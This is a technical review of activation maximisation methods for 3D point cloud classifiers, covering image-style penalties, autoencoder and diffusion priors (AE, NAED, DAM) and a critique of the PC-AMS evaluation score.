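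The attacks by Tan and Kotthaus show that such an outline has little to do with the class score. In a second version of the attack, they moved one point at first and added another each time the attack failed. In 99.0% of attempts, they made PointNet predict the class it had originally scored lowest, which took 13 points on average. The other 1,011 points still showed the original object. If someone started from a chair and maximised "airplane", the result could be a chair with a few stray points that PointNet confidently classifies as an airplane. If the target were "chair" instead, a few stray points could raise the score in the same way, but this could go unnoticed because the result would still look like a chair.

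### Penalties borrowed from images

Image researchers had dealt with noisy results by adding simple priors, so the obvious next step was to try these on points. Nguyen and colleagues write the update for many of them as

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $r$ makes the image slightly more regular before each gradient step. For L2 decay, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the operator as

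$$r(x) = (1-\theta)\,x ,$$

which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents as one possible choice. It pulls every value towards zero by the same small fraction. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$r(x)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$ on the grid and the weights add up to 1. Total variation is a penalty on the differences between adjacent values, which along one line of pixels is

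$$R(x) = \sum_i \lvert x_{i+1} - x_i \rvert .$$

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) used it as part of a natural-image prior in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*.

All three rely on the pixel grid. Total variation does so most obviously, because it depends on which value comes next. In a point cloud, the next point in the list can be anywhere on the object. Three points on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1 have a total variation of 1 if listed in that order, but 1.5 if listed as 0, 1, 0.5. PointNet gives both lists the same score. Blurring along the list has the same problem, because it can average a point on a chair's leg with one on its back.

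L2 decay doesn't compare values with their neighbours, but it does rely on pixels staying in place when their values shrink. Shrinking an extreme pixel value makes the pixel less conspicuous among those around it, whereas shrinking a point's coordinates moves the point towards the origin. A critical point has a gradient that can counteract this pull, but the other points don't. With $\theta = 0.001$, a point without a gradient is at 37% of its original distance from the origin after 1,000 steps and at less than 1% after 5,000.

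*Flow AM* uses plain AM and these penalties as baselines for its own method, which matches intermediate activations. The first three columns of numbers are for PointNet trained on ModelNet40. The last two give the CD for PointNet trained on ShapeNet and for PointNet++ trained on ModelNet40.

| Method | Logit | CD | FID | CD, ShapeNet | CD, PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AM | 16.6 | 0.324 | 0.176 | 0.304 | 0.116 |
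| L2 decay | 6.3 | 0.139 | 0.256 | 0.544 | 0.272 |
| Gaussian blur | 6.2 | 0.148 | 0.420 | 0.507 | 0.225 |
| Total variation | 6.0 | 0.376 | 0.092 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

L2 decay more than halved the CD in the first setting, but this may be because the cloud shrank towards the origin. A cloud that has shrunk to a single point at the origin has a CD equal to the distance from the origin to the nearest part of the real object, which is small for any object with a surface near its centre. The higher FID also suggests shrinkage, because FID tends to be lower when points are more spread out. In the other two settings, L2 decay and blur made the CD worse, and total variation made it better. *Flow AM* reports that none of the three gave recognisable objects on either network.

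In the first setting, every method still reached a typical probability of more than 99% for the target class, so the fall in the logit from 16.6 to about 6 matters less than its size suggests. On ShapeNet, the logit overstates the network's confidence. L2 decay had a higher logit there than plain AM (14.6 against 9.5), but its average log-softmax of −2.9 corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The search had raised the logits of other classes even further, so even the network being explained usually didn't classify the "class-optimal" shape as its target class.

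The formulas in the supplement to *Flow AM* also leave some doubt about exactly what the experiment tested. The L2 decay formula has an extra factor of $x_t$, which would multiply the coordinates by one another. Total variation has a plus sign, which would push successive points apart instead of together. These may be misprints, but the plus sign would fit the results for PointNet on ModelNet40. There, total variation gave a higher CD and a lower FID than plain AM, as one would expect from a more spread-out cloud.

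### A student project on PointNet++

Agarwalla, Mittal and Gupta, three students at Carnegie Mellon University, tried something very similar in *Inverting 3D Deep Learning Architectures*. They called it model inversion, which means searching for an input that produces a given output. They took a PointNet++ trained on ModelNet40 and minimised the cross-entropy between its output probabilities and a target of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class. This cross-entropy equals $-\log p_c$, so apart from the smoothing described below, their procedure is AM on the log-softmax. The report is unreviewed and includes pictures of a few classes but no measurements of the point clouds.

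In every run, the network assigned the final cloud to the target class. The students describe the person as a vertical pole, the car as four corners, and the airplane as wingtips and a nose. They conclude that PointNet++ captures an object's global shape and ignores finer details.

That conclusion is generous, since they knew which class each cloud was meant to show, and a vertical pole could also be a lamp or a bottle. But one would expect critical points to end up at corners, wing tips and a nose, so the directions the points move in may carry some information about the class even when the whole cloud is unrecognisable. PointNet++ may also be an easier case than PointNet, since *Flow AM* reports a much lower CD for plain AM on it.

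Agarwalla and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on where the points start. When they scattered the points at random between −0.2 and 0.2, the optimisation barely moved them and the result still looked random. Starting with all the points at or very near zero worked better. In Tan's experiment on PointNet, neither start gave a recognisable object.

Their smoothing step avoids the problem with list order, because it defines a point's neighbours by distance. After every ten updates, they moved each point $p_i$ towards its $K$ nearest neighbours:

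$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j}(p_j - p_i).$$

The students set $\lambda$ to 1, which replaces each point with the average of its neighbours. The clouds became somewhat rounder but no easier to recognise, and the car got slightly worse. Tan gives two reasons why image penalties fail on point clouds: the points have no order, and the networks learn sparse features. For the second he cites Gupta, Watson and Yin, although their pruning result concerns voxel networks. The students' result is weak evidence that the lack of order isn't the main obstacle. Averaging over true neighbours pulls a stray point back towards the cluster, but the next gradient steps can send it out again. The points in the cluster still have little or no gradient to arrange them into a car.

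## Autoencoder priors: the first recognisable class shapes for point clouds

After plain gradient ascent on the points failed, Tan put a trained shape generator in front of the classifier and optimised the generator's input instead, as image researchers had done before him. The results look like tables, cars and airplanes, and as far as he knows they were the first recognisable class-optimal shapes for a point cloud network. He built three versions of the generator and a score to compare them, but the score is less reliable than judging the shapes by eye.

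### Searching over codes

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. Tan follows a design from *Learning Representations and Generative Models for 3D Point Clouds* (Achlioptas, Diamanti and colleagues, 2017). The encoder resembles PointNet up to its max-pooling layer, which here outputs a code of 128 numbers. The decoder uses fully connected layers to turn the code into the coordinates of all the points.

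Once the autoencoder is trained, activation maximisation (AM) can search for the best code $V$ instead of the best coordinates. With $g$ for the decoder and $a_c$ for the class logit, it looks for

$$V^* = \arg\max_V \, a_c(g(V)).$$

By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the code adds up a contribution from every point $p_i$ of the decoded cloud:

$$\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial V} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial V}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial p_i}.$$

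In PointNet, most points still contribute nothing to this sum, because max pooling selects none of their features. But changing the code generally moves every point, including those with no gradient of their own.

The score $2\max(x) + \max(y)$ from the four-point example shows the difference. Suppose a decoder takes a width $w$ and a height $h$ and spreads points along the edges of a rectangle with one corner at the origin. The score is then $2w + h$. Starting from $w = 0.9$ and $h = 0.8$, one step of size 0.1 gives $w = 1.1$ and $h = 0.9$, and the score rises from 2.6 to 3.1, as before. But now every point except the one at the origin has moved, and the points still form a rectangle.

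A real decoder has learned a much richer family of shapes, but it can still reach only a thin slice of all possible clouds, because a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates and a code has only 128 numbers. Training makes this slice pass close to real objects. Achlioptas and colleagues found that moving gradually from one object's code to another's gave a series of plausible intermediate shapes, whereas averaging the raw coordinates of two cars does not give an intermediate car. They could also add armrests to a chair by adding a suitable vector to its code.

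The armrests also show how a decoder can introduce features that don't raise the classifier's score. In the training data, chairs with armrests were on average 13% shorter than chairs without them, and the edited chairs were shorter too. If a classifier's "chair" score depended on armrests but not on height, a search over codes could still return a short chair.

The decoder is also not guaranteed to work for codes unlike those of real objects, and the search has no hard limit to keep it away from them. Tan's small steps may help. At his learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a constant derivative of 1 would change a number in the code by only 0.1 over the full 20,000 iterations. The actual change depends on how steep the score was, which he doesn't report.

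### AE, the plain autoencoder

The first design, AE, trains the autoencoder with nothing but a Chamfer loss. For a real cloud $P_x$ and its reconstruction $P_g$, Tan gives this as

$$L_C = \frac{1}{|P_g|} \sum_{p \in P_x} \min_{q \in P_g} \lVert p - q \rVert_2 .$$

The loss sums over the real points, so it penalises missing parts but not stray points. The Chamfer distance (CD) that Tan later uses to evaluate the shapes sums over the generated points, so it penalises only stray points. Achlioptas and colleagues added both directions together. If Tan's code matches his formula, nothing in AE's training penalised the decoder for leaving a few points in empty space.

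To generate a shape for a class, the procedure in the published version works as follows.

1. Average the dataset and encode the result to get a starting code.
2. Decode the code into a point cloud, and pass this cloud through the encoder and decoder once more.
3. Feed the second cloud to the classifier, read off the target logit, and backpropagate all the way to the code.
4. Update the code and repeat, adding Gaussian noise to it whenever the search gets stuck. Stop after 20,000 iterations.

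Running the cloud through the autoencoder twice tightens the prior a little, because the second pass removes details that the encoder can't represent. Tan does this mainly so that all three designs follow the same procedure.

In the preprint, the search starts from the code of the average point cloud because random starts often led to a local optimum, which Tan attributes to the starting shapes being too unlike real objects. The average is a strange remedy, since it is only a small ball of points near the centre, and the encoder was not trained on such shapes. Averaging the codes of real objects would have been a more natural way to get a typical starting point. The Lamarr Institute's *Explainability Methods for Point Clouds II*, a blog post by Tan, instead describes a random starting vector, so it isn't certain which version produced which picture.

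AE has no class labels, and a ball of averaged points carries little information about the class. So if the search for "chair" produces a chair and the search for "airplane" produces an airplane, it must have been mainly the classifier that guided the search toward each class. The decoder may still have supplied the legs and wings.

### AED and NAED

AE's shapes for a class all look much alike. Tan's second design, AED, is meant to increase their variety by adding a discriminator $D$, a network that outputs a number near 1 for real clouds and near 0 for reconstructed ones. The discriminator learns by minimising

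$$L_D = D(P_g) - D(P_x),$$

which ranges from −1, when it separates the two perfectly, to 1. The autoencoder learns to raise $D(P_g)$ at the same time. Because the discriminator improved faster, Tan trained only one of the two on each batch: the autoencoder when $L_D$ was below 0, and the discriminator otherwise. Below −0.75, he also added noise to the discriminator's parameters to weaken it.

AED also compares the features of points. After the encoder's second layer, each point has 128 features, and the feature loss $L_F$ is a Chamfer loss on these features instead of on positions. A reconstructed point close to its original can still increase this loss if the encoder responds to it differently. The complete loss for the autoencoder is

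$$L_{AED} = L_C + L_F - D(P_g),$$

with all weights set to 1. The published formula has one more minus sign in front of the last term, which would train the autoencoder to produce clouds that the discriminator recognises as fake. This is presumably a misprint.

The third design, NAED, adds a second feature loss, $L_{F2}$, and Gaussian noise during training. $L_{F2}$ compares the encoder's output after max-pooling, which is one vector for the whole object, so it covers global shape, while $L_F$ covers local features. The noise has a variance of 10⁻⁵, or a standard deviation of about 0.003. The preprint adds it to the autoencoder's parameters, whereas the published version adds it to the output of every encoder layer. Either would make the decoder less sensitive to small errors in the code. The two versions report the same results even though the procedures differ.

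To generate a class shape, AED and NAED maximise the discriminator's realism score along with the logit. They also take longer than AE. Tan's later *DAM* paper reports that reaching comparable quality takes 48 seconds per shape with AE, 201 with NAED and 459 with AED. At that rate, AED would need about 51 hours to generate ten shapes for each of 40 classes.

### The composite score

Tan argues that asking people to judge the shapes is costly and subjective, so he evaluates them with a formula. It combines CD and the Fréchet distance (FID), both of which are better when lower, with a third measure, the modified Inception Score (m-IS):

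$$\text{PC-AMS} = \text{m-IS} - \frac{\ln \text{FID} + \ln \text{CD}}{2}.$$

For NAED on PointNet, m-IS is 1.461, FID is 0.014 and CD is 0.074. The logarithms of FID and CD are −4.27 and −2.60. Subtracting their mean from m-IS gives a PC-AMS of 1.461 + 3.44, or about 4.90. Tan reports 4.89, and rounding accounts for the difference. Halving either distance adds 0.35 to the score, whatever its initial value.

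The original Inception Score evaluates image generators by passing their pictures through a classifier. It is high if the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) objects that nobody can judge the trade-off between quality and diversity from this score alone, because it merges the two into one number. Gurumurthy, Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2017), in *DeLiGAN*, modified the score to measure variety within a class. Their version compares the classifier's predictions for pairs of samples $x_i$ and $x_j$ from the same class:

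$$\text{m-IS} = \exp\left( \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\mathbb{E}_{x_j}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x_i)\,\Vert\,p(y|x_j)\big)\right).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. The lowest possible m-IS is therefore 1.

### Results on three classifiers and two datasets

In Tan's pictures, AE gives the most reliable outlines, but its five tables are nearly identical, and its ShapeNet airplanes differ only slightly in position. AED's shapes vary more, though some are unrecognisable, especially when the classifier is PointNet++. NAED's shapes vary the most and are more consistent in quality than AED's. Tan used them to check objects labelled "plant" that PointNet had classified as vases.

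The table gives his measurements, with ModelNet40 in the first nine rows. EMD is the earth mover's distance, which pairs each generated point with a different real point so that the total movement is as small as possible. Lower EMD is better, and PC-AMS does not include EMD.

| Design | Classifier or dataset | m-IS | FID | CD | EMD | PC-AMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE | PointNet | 1.085 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 143 | 4.71 |
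| AED | PointNet | 1.124 | 0.018 | 0.086 | 241 | 4.37 |
| NAED | PointNet | 1.461 | 0.014 | 0.074 | 208 | 4.89 |
| AE | PointNet++ | 1.103 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 134 | 5.12 |
| AED | PointNet++ | 1.107 | 0.020 | 0.122 | 255 | 4.12 |
| NAED | PointNet++ | 1.866 | 0.011 | 0.072 | 236 | 5.43 |
| AE | DGCNN | 1.020 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 253 | 4.43 |
| AED | DGCNN | 1.358 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 343 | 4.63 |
| NAED | DGCNN | 1.316 | 0.015 | 0.109 | 336 | 4.52 |
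| AE | ShapeNet | 1.012 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 148 | 4.57 |
| AED | ShapeNet | 1.146 | 0.012 | 0.076 | 208 | 4.65 |
| NAED | ShapeNet | 1.157 | 0.011 | 0.067 | 204 | 4.75 |

NAED has the highest PC-AMS in every setting except on DGCNN, where AED leads. AE has the lowest CD and EMD in every setting. Its CD is more than twice as high on DGCNN as on PointNet, although AE's training loss doesn't involve the classifier. Tan doesn't say whether he used the same trained autoencoder for both classifiers. If he did, the difference must come from the search, which would mean that DGCNN pulled the codes further from typical objects.

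The row for NAED on PointNet is in doubt because both the preprint and the published version give these results twice, with different values. The table above has the first set. The second set differs only slightly in m-IS (1.578), FID (0.018), CD (0.071) and PC-AMS (4.92), but its EMD is 353 instead of 208, almost as bad as the 364 for plain AM started with all points at zero. Tan may have copied the second set from another run. His later papers repeat the first. The published version otherwise keeps the preprint's numbers for the three designs and adds image penalties as baselines, with PC-AMS values between 2.38 and 2.67.

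Neither version reports how strongly the shapes activate their target class, but *Flow AM* does for PointNet on ModelNet40. The average logit is 10.5 for AE, 8.1 for NAED and 7.0 for AED, against 16.6 for plain AM. The log-softmax values correspond to typical class probabilities of 91%, 55% and 47%, while plain AM's scattered points reach more than 99.9%. PointNet therefore gives a typical AED "table" only a moderate probability of being a table, even though the search was meant to find the shape it scores highest. Since Tan maximised the logit, the scores of similar classes such as "desk" may also have risen. *Flow AM* suggests another cause, that the generator's gradients often conflict with the classifier's.

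Shapes with a low activation can still be useful, because the highest-scoring realistic table may well score lower than a few points placed far out in space. But the low activation leaves open how much the classifier contributed, and *Flow AM* adds to this doubt by showing that AE still produces recognisable shapes after half of the classifier's parameters have been disabled. Tan's tables also omit a simple control, the decoder's output before the search begins. If that output already had a CD of about 0.05 and looked like furniture, the measurements would mostly describe the decoder.

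### Unrecognisable shapes with good scores

PC-AMS ranks all three generative designs above every other method Tan tried on PointNet, which agrees with the pictures. Its ranking of the seven non-generative methods is less consistent with them. Plain AM from random points ranks first among these, although its clouds are unrecognisable. Its m-IS is 1.081, and its FID of 0.016 and CD of 0.245 together add 2.77, for a total of 3.85. Starting from a real object scores only 3.57, although the result still outlines a real object.

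FID causes this result. The real-object start gains 0.53 from its much better CD but loses 0.75 on FID and another 0.07 on m-IS. Tan's test with spreading random points had already shown this weakness in FID. In a second version of that test, he drew the points from a normal distribution around the centre and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.1 in ten steps. FID had dropped sharply by the time the standard deviation reached 0.02, and from about 0.05 it no longer distinguished the random clouds from real objects of the class. At 0.05, the cloud is a small ball whose points lie on average only 0.08 from the centre, in a space where objects have a radius of up to 1.

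Adding Chamfer distance (CD) to the score helps, but the one-way version doesn't penalise missing parts. If all 1,024 generated points sit on one leg of a real table, their one-way CD to that table is zero, and it would also be small for other tables with a leg in about the same place. Achlioptas and colleagues warn that even the two-way CD misses certain pathological cases.

EMD would penalise the heap on the table leg, because it pairs each real point with a different generated point, so most of the heap would have to move to the tabletop. *Point-set Distances for Learning Representations of 3D Point Clouds* (2021) points out that making a distance of this type small also makes the Chamfer distance small, so EMD is the stricter of the two. EMD also ranks the two starts in the comparison above correctly, with 229 for the real-object start and 414 for the random one. Tan reported these numbers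 in the same table but left EMD out of the score.

A more basic problem is that the m-IS term compares predictions, not geometry. If a network classifies an office chair, a deck chair and a stool-like chair as "chair" with the same probabilities, their m-IS is 1, the minimum, however different they look. Two nearly identical shapes can score higher. If a two-class classifier gives one shape probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.5, m-IS is about 1.55, which is higher than NAED's. If it puts them in opposite classes, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, m-IS is about 985. Tan states that m-IS cannot exceed the number of classes, which is true of the original Inception Score but not of this pairwise version.

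Gurumurthy and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping samples by the class the classifier predicts, so samples in a group at least share their most probable class. Tan describes his groups as shapes with the same label. If "label" means the target class, a misclassified shape stays in the group and raises the score.

Tests in the supplement to *DAM* suggest that this happens. Tan also reports the success rate there, meaning the share of shapes that the classifier assigns to the intended class. One generator, trained without class labels, had a success rate of 3.8%, hardly better than the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 classes. Its PC-AMS was 4.88, practically the same as NAED's. Another variant had a success rate of 99.7% but a slightly lower PC-AMS of 4.83. The first generator scored higher only because its m-IS was 1.412, compared with 1.134 for the second. PC-AMS is meant to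 include representativity, but it can be higher for shapes that the classifier rarely assigns to the intended class.

This undermines the ranking of Tan's designs. On PointNet, the two distances contribute 3.63 to AE's score and 3.44 to NAED's, so NAED wins only because its m-IS is 0.38 higher. Some of that difference surely reflects the variety visible in the pictures, but some may come from shapes that PointNet does not assign to their intended class, which would fit the typical probability of 55%.

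The ablations, in which Tan (2023) removed one component at a time, are hard to interpret for the same reason. AED has a PC-AMS of 4.37, which rises to 4.44 without its discriminator and 4.56 without its feature loss, so each component lowered the score. The discriminator was meant to increase variety, but m-IS was higher without it, at 1.333 against 1.124. For NAED, removing the noise lowers PC-AMS from 4.89 to 4.52, and removing the second feature loss lowers it to 4.71, the same as AE's score. Tan cautions that the components interact and that people would disagree about how to weight variety against closeness to real objects. Noise during training has the largest effect of the four components. It lowers FID and raises m-IS but worsens CD, from 0.059 to 0.074.

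## Diffusion priors: guiding a point cloud generator with the classifier

Tan's AE autoencoder was fairly quick but made nearly identical shapes for a class, while his AED and NAED designs made more varied shapes but took minutes per shape. In January 2024 he replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model. The resulting method, DAM (Diffusion Activation Maximization), turns random noise into an object in 250 steps and uses the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the chosen class. It is faster than its predecessors and scores higher, but in the main experiment PointNet assigns only 61.5% of the finished shapes to the intended class.

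### Adding noise and removing it

*Deep Sketch-Based 3D Modeling* (2026) describes how diffusion models learn to generate shapes. Training adds Gaussian noise to real shapes in small steps until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. In a point cloud, each step shrinks every coordinate slightly and adds a small random displacement:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon_t ,$$

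where $\varepsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta_t$ sets how much of it step $t$ adds. Several steps combine into one:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon .$$

In DAM, $\alpha_t$ follows a cosine curve from 1 for the untouched object to 0 at step 250. After 25 steps, a coordinate of 0.80 has shrunk to 0.79, and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 0.16. After 125 steps, the coordinate has shrunk to 0.57 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. After 250 steps, the coordinate has shrunk to 0.

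The model cannot undo a noising step exactly, because many different clouds could have led to the same noisy one. It therefore predicts a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\Sigma_t$ for the slightly cleaner cloud and samples from that distribution. Starting from fresh noise and repeating this 250 times produces a new object.

Tan prefers diffusion models to autoencoders because they had been better at generating images and because they handle the noise on each point separately, so the order of the points doesn't matter. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) likewise treats the points of a cloud as independent draws from one distribution, which describes the shape. The points still need a shared description of the shape, or some would form a round table and others a square one. In the model by Luo and Hu that Tan adapts, this description is a code $z$ for the whole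 object, which an encoder similar to PointNet computes during training.

### One run of DAM

The classifier influences the generator through classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced for images. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) describes it as using the gradients of a separately trained classifier to pull samples towards a class, with some loss of variety. For a class $c$, DAM works as follows.

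1. Pass a random cloud through the encoder to get a shape code $z$, and start from 1,024 points of pure noise.
2. Attach the code and the class label to the coordinates of every point. For ModelNet40 the label is a list of 40 numbers, with a 1 for class $c$ and zeros elsewhere.
3. Let the generator predict $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ from this input.
4. Pass the noisy cloud $x_t$ to two classifiers: $F$, the one to be explained, and $F'$, a copy trained on noisy shapes. Compute the gradient of the log-softmax for class $c$ in each.
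5. Shift the predicted mean along these gradients and draw the next cloud:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\mu_t + s\,\Sigma_t\big(W\,\nabla \log F_c(x_t) + (1-W)\,\nabla \log F'_c(x_t,t)\big),\; \Sigma_t\Big).$$

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until all 250 noising steps have been reversed.

The weight $W$ divides the guidance between the two classifiers, and $s$ sets the guidance's strength. DAM goes through its steps only once, whereas the search over an autoencoder's codes runs for 20,000 iterations. Tan acknowledges that the single pass limits how much the guidance can change a shape.

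In theory, guidance with an accurate classifier produces shapes roughly in proportion to

$$p(x \mid c)\; F_c(x)^{s},$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ is the generator's own distribution for the label. Take two equally realistic chairs, to which the classifier gives chair probabilities of 0.001 and almost 1. With $s = 1$, the first is a thousand times less likely to appear. Tan reports using $s = 10^{-4}$, at which it is only 0.07% less likely, so the classifier would make practically no difference. But when he changed the quantity being maximised, the results changed a great deal, which such weak guidance can't explain. Either the gradients behaved very differently from what the theory assumes, or the code applies the scale in some other way.

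### The copy trained on noisy shapes

The classifier $F$ was trained on finished objects, so its gradient may be a poor guide for turning a ball of random points into a chair. *Generative Shape Reconstruction with Geometry-Guided Langevin Dynamics* (2026) identifies this as the practical limit of classifier guidance in general, because the method requires a loss that is valid for noisy data.

Tan's $F'$ has the same architecture as $F$. It starts from the trained $F$ and continues training on shapes with different amounts of noise. He indicates how noisy a shape is by appending the step number, written as eight binary digits, to the coordinates of every point, so step 200 becomes 11001000. $F'$ is about 81% accurate, compared with 89.2% for $F$.

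At the start, $W$ is close to 0 and nearly all the guidance comes from $F'$. By the end, $W$ is 1 and only $F$ guides the shape. The paper doesn't give the values in between. If $W$ rose evenly, $F'$ would supply most of the guidance for the first 125 steps, and by then the object's coordinates already carry as much weight as the noise. Much of the coarse form, such as whether the cloud becomes tall or flat, might therefore develop under the guidance of a network other than the one being explained. The two networks probably respond to similar features, since $F'$ started as a copy of $F$, but Tan doesn't measure how well their gradients agree.

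One could avoid $F'$ by estimating the finished object at every step and passing that estimate to $F$. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) works this way. According to *Generative Shape Reconstruction*, researchers have used DPS to reconstruct point clouds, but it does not extend well to generators that work on codes instead of points. The early estimates would also be vague, so $F$ would still receive some unusual inputs.

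### The Point Diffusion Transformer

Tan designed his own network for the generator, the Point Diffusion Transformer (PDT). Its two main blocks use self-attention, which computes three lists of numbers for each point: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for point $i$ is a weighted sum of all the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ is large if the query of point $i$ matches the key of point $j$. The first block computes all three lists from the input. The second computes its queries and keys from the input plus the first block's output, but takes its values from the original input. The other layers process each point separately with the same weights.

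Shuffling the input points shuffles the PDT's outputs in the same way, because the sum over $j$ doesn't depend on order. This property is the counterpart of PointNet's symmetry for a network that needs one output per point. An ordinary fully connected layer across the whole list of points would lack it.

Tan also says that the points in the PDT are independent of one another, which should give cleaner gradients. The design as described supports only the claim about order, because in standard self-attention every output depends on the values of all the points. Symmetry under reordering doesn't imply independence. For example, the average position of a cloud is the same in any order, but it changes when a single point moves.

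### Scores and running time

Tan evaluated DAM with the same measures he used for his autoencoders. The table shows his results; all but the second row use the ModelNet40 dataset.

| Classifier or dataset | m-IS | FID | CD | EMD | PC-AMS | Highest earlier PC-AMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 1.781 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 134 | 5.68 | 4.89 (NAED) |
| ShapeNet | 1.706 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 146 | 5.45 | 4.75 (NAED) |
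| PointNet++ | 1.695 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 134 | 5.62 | 5.43 (NAED) |
| DGCNN | 1.758 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 131 | 5.58 | 4.63 (AED) |
| PointMLP | 1.49 | 0.009 | 0.047 | 130 | 5.37 | not tested |

DAM has the highest PC-AMS in all four settings where a comparison is possible. On PointNet, it leads NAED by 0.79, of which 0.32 comes from m-IS and the rest from the two distances, so its shapes are measurably closer to real objects than NAED's. It leads AE, which scored 4.71, by 0.97, but 0.70 of that comes from m-IS and the rest from FID, while AE's CD is marginally better. On PointNet++, AE has the same FID as DAM and a lower CD. Tan (2025) concedes in *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision*, the dissertation that collects this work, that DAM's shapes are not clearly easier to recognise than AE's, and attributes DAM's advantage to their variety.

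DAM's CD on ModelNet40 stays between 0.045 and 0.048 for all four classifiers, whereas AE's ranges from 0.041 to 0.105. Tan concludes that DAM performs well whatever the classifier's architecture, but the scores would likely be just as stable if the generator determined most of the shape and the classifier changed little. Tan also argues that comparing DAM with ordinary shape generators would be unfair, since they don't have to represent a classifier. That is reasonable when comparing quality, but Tan doesn't report a control run of the PDT with $s = 0$, which would show how much of the 5.68 the generator achieves without guidance.

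DAM takes 12.35 seconds per shape and is about 4 times as fast as AE, 16 times as fast as NAED and 37 times as fast as AED. Ten shapes for each of 40 classes take about 82 minutes. These times don't include training. Each new classifier also needs its own $F'$, which the autoencoder methods don't require.

Tan also used DAM to trace which points matter during a run, to merge two classes into one shape and to visualise hidden layers.

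### Which target to maximise

Tan ran DAM on PointNet with each of the three possible targets and recorded how often PointNet assigned the result to the intended class.

| Target | Assigned to intended class | m-IS | FID | CD | EMD | PC-AMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.049 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 135 | 4.01 |
| Softmax | 99.7% | 1.134 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 142 | 4.83 |
| Log-softmax | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 134 | 5.68 |

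He chose log-softmax because it has the highest PC-AMS. Its success rate means PointNet misclassified 154 of the 400 shapes.

The m-IS term favours this outcome because it rises when the classifier's predictions differ between shapes intended to be the same class. Suppose PointNet gives six of ten intended chairs a 90% probability of being a chair and 10% of being a stool, and the other four 20% and 80%. The m-IS is then about 1.8, roughly DAM's value, because four of the shapes have failed.

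Tan takes the m-IS of 1.049 as a sign that the logit target "barely" achieves representativeness or diversity. But 99.0% of these shapes reach the intended class, so the claim about representativeness can't be right if the term means how strongly a shape activates its class. The claim about diversity may be right, but m-IS can't establish it.

However, m-IS is only part of the reason for preferring log-softmax. Log-softmax leads the logit target by 1.67, of which 0.73 comes from m-IS and nearly all the rest from FID, which is five times as high for logits. It leads softmax by 0.85, and three quarters of that comes from m-IS. In Tan's pictures, the airplanes made with logits have more stray points, and those made with softmax are misshapen. The stray points make sense, because the gradient of the log-softmax shrinks as the class probability approaches 1, while the logit's gradient can keep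 pushing points outwards.

The success rate for softmax is hard to explain. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of log-softmax but is much weaker while the class probability is low, which is when guidance is most needed. Yet softmax guidance reached the intended class 99.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for log-softmax. Tan may have used different guidance scales for the two, although the paper gives only one. Alternatively, the generator may already produce recognisable members of the class from the label it receives, and strong guidance may then spoil some of them. But that wouldn't explain why the logit target, whose gradient doesn't fade either, succeeded 99.0% of the time. The run with $s = 0$ would help here too, because if the unguided generator succeeded in 99% of cases, log-softmax guidance would be lowering the success rate.

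It is misleading to call DAM's shapes class-optimal, because the method takes one random path through the generator and doesn't search for the highest-scoring shape. With log-softmax, PointNet often scores the resulting shape higher for another class. With logits, the success rate is 99.0%, but this doesn't prove that the whole object matters to the score, because a few stray points can be enough to change PointNet's prediction. A more informative evaluation would report the logit and the success rate alongside the distances, and measure variety from the geometry of the shapes. To find out what PointNet scores highly, one could also generate many shapes and keep only those with the highest scores.

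### Removing F' and other changes

Tan's tests of DAM's remaining components show the same conflict between the score and the success rate. The first row is the complete method on PointNet, and each other row is the same method with one change.

| Version of DAM | Assigned to intended class | m-IS | FID | CD | PC-AMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 5.68 |
| Guidance from $F$ only, without $F'$ | 63.75% | 1.374 | 0.012 | 0.045 | 5.11 |
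| Random code instead of an encoded random cloud | 68.0% | 1.38 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 5.31 |
| Luo and Hu's generator with labels, instead of the PDT | 70.2% | 1.438 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 5.41 |

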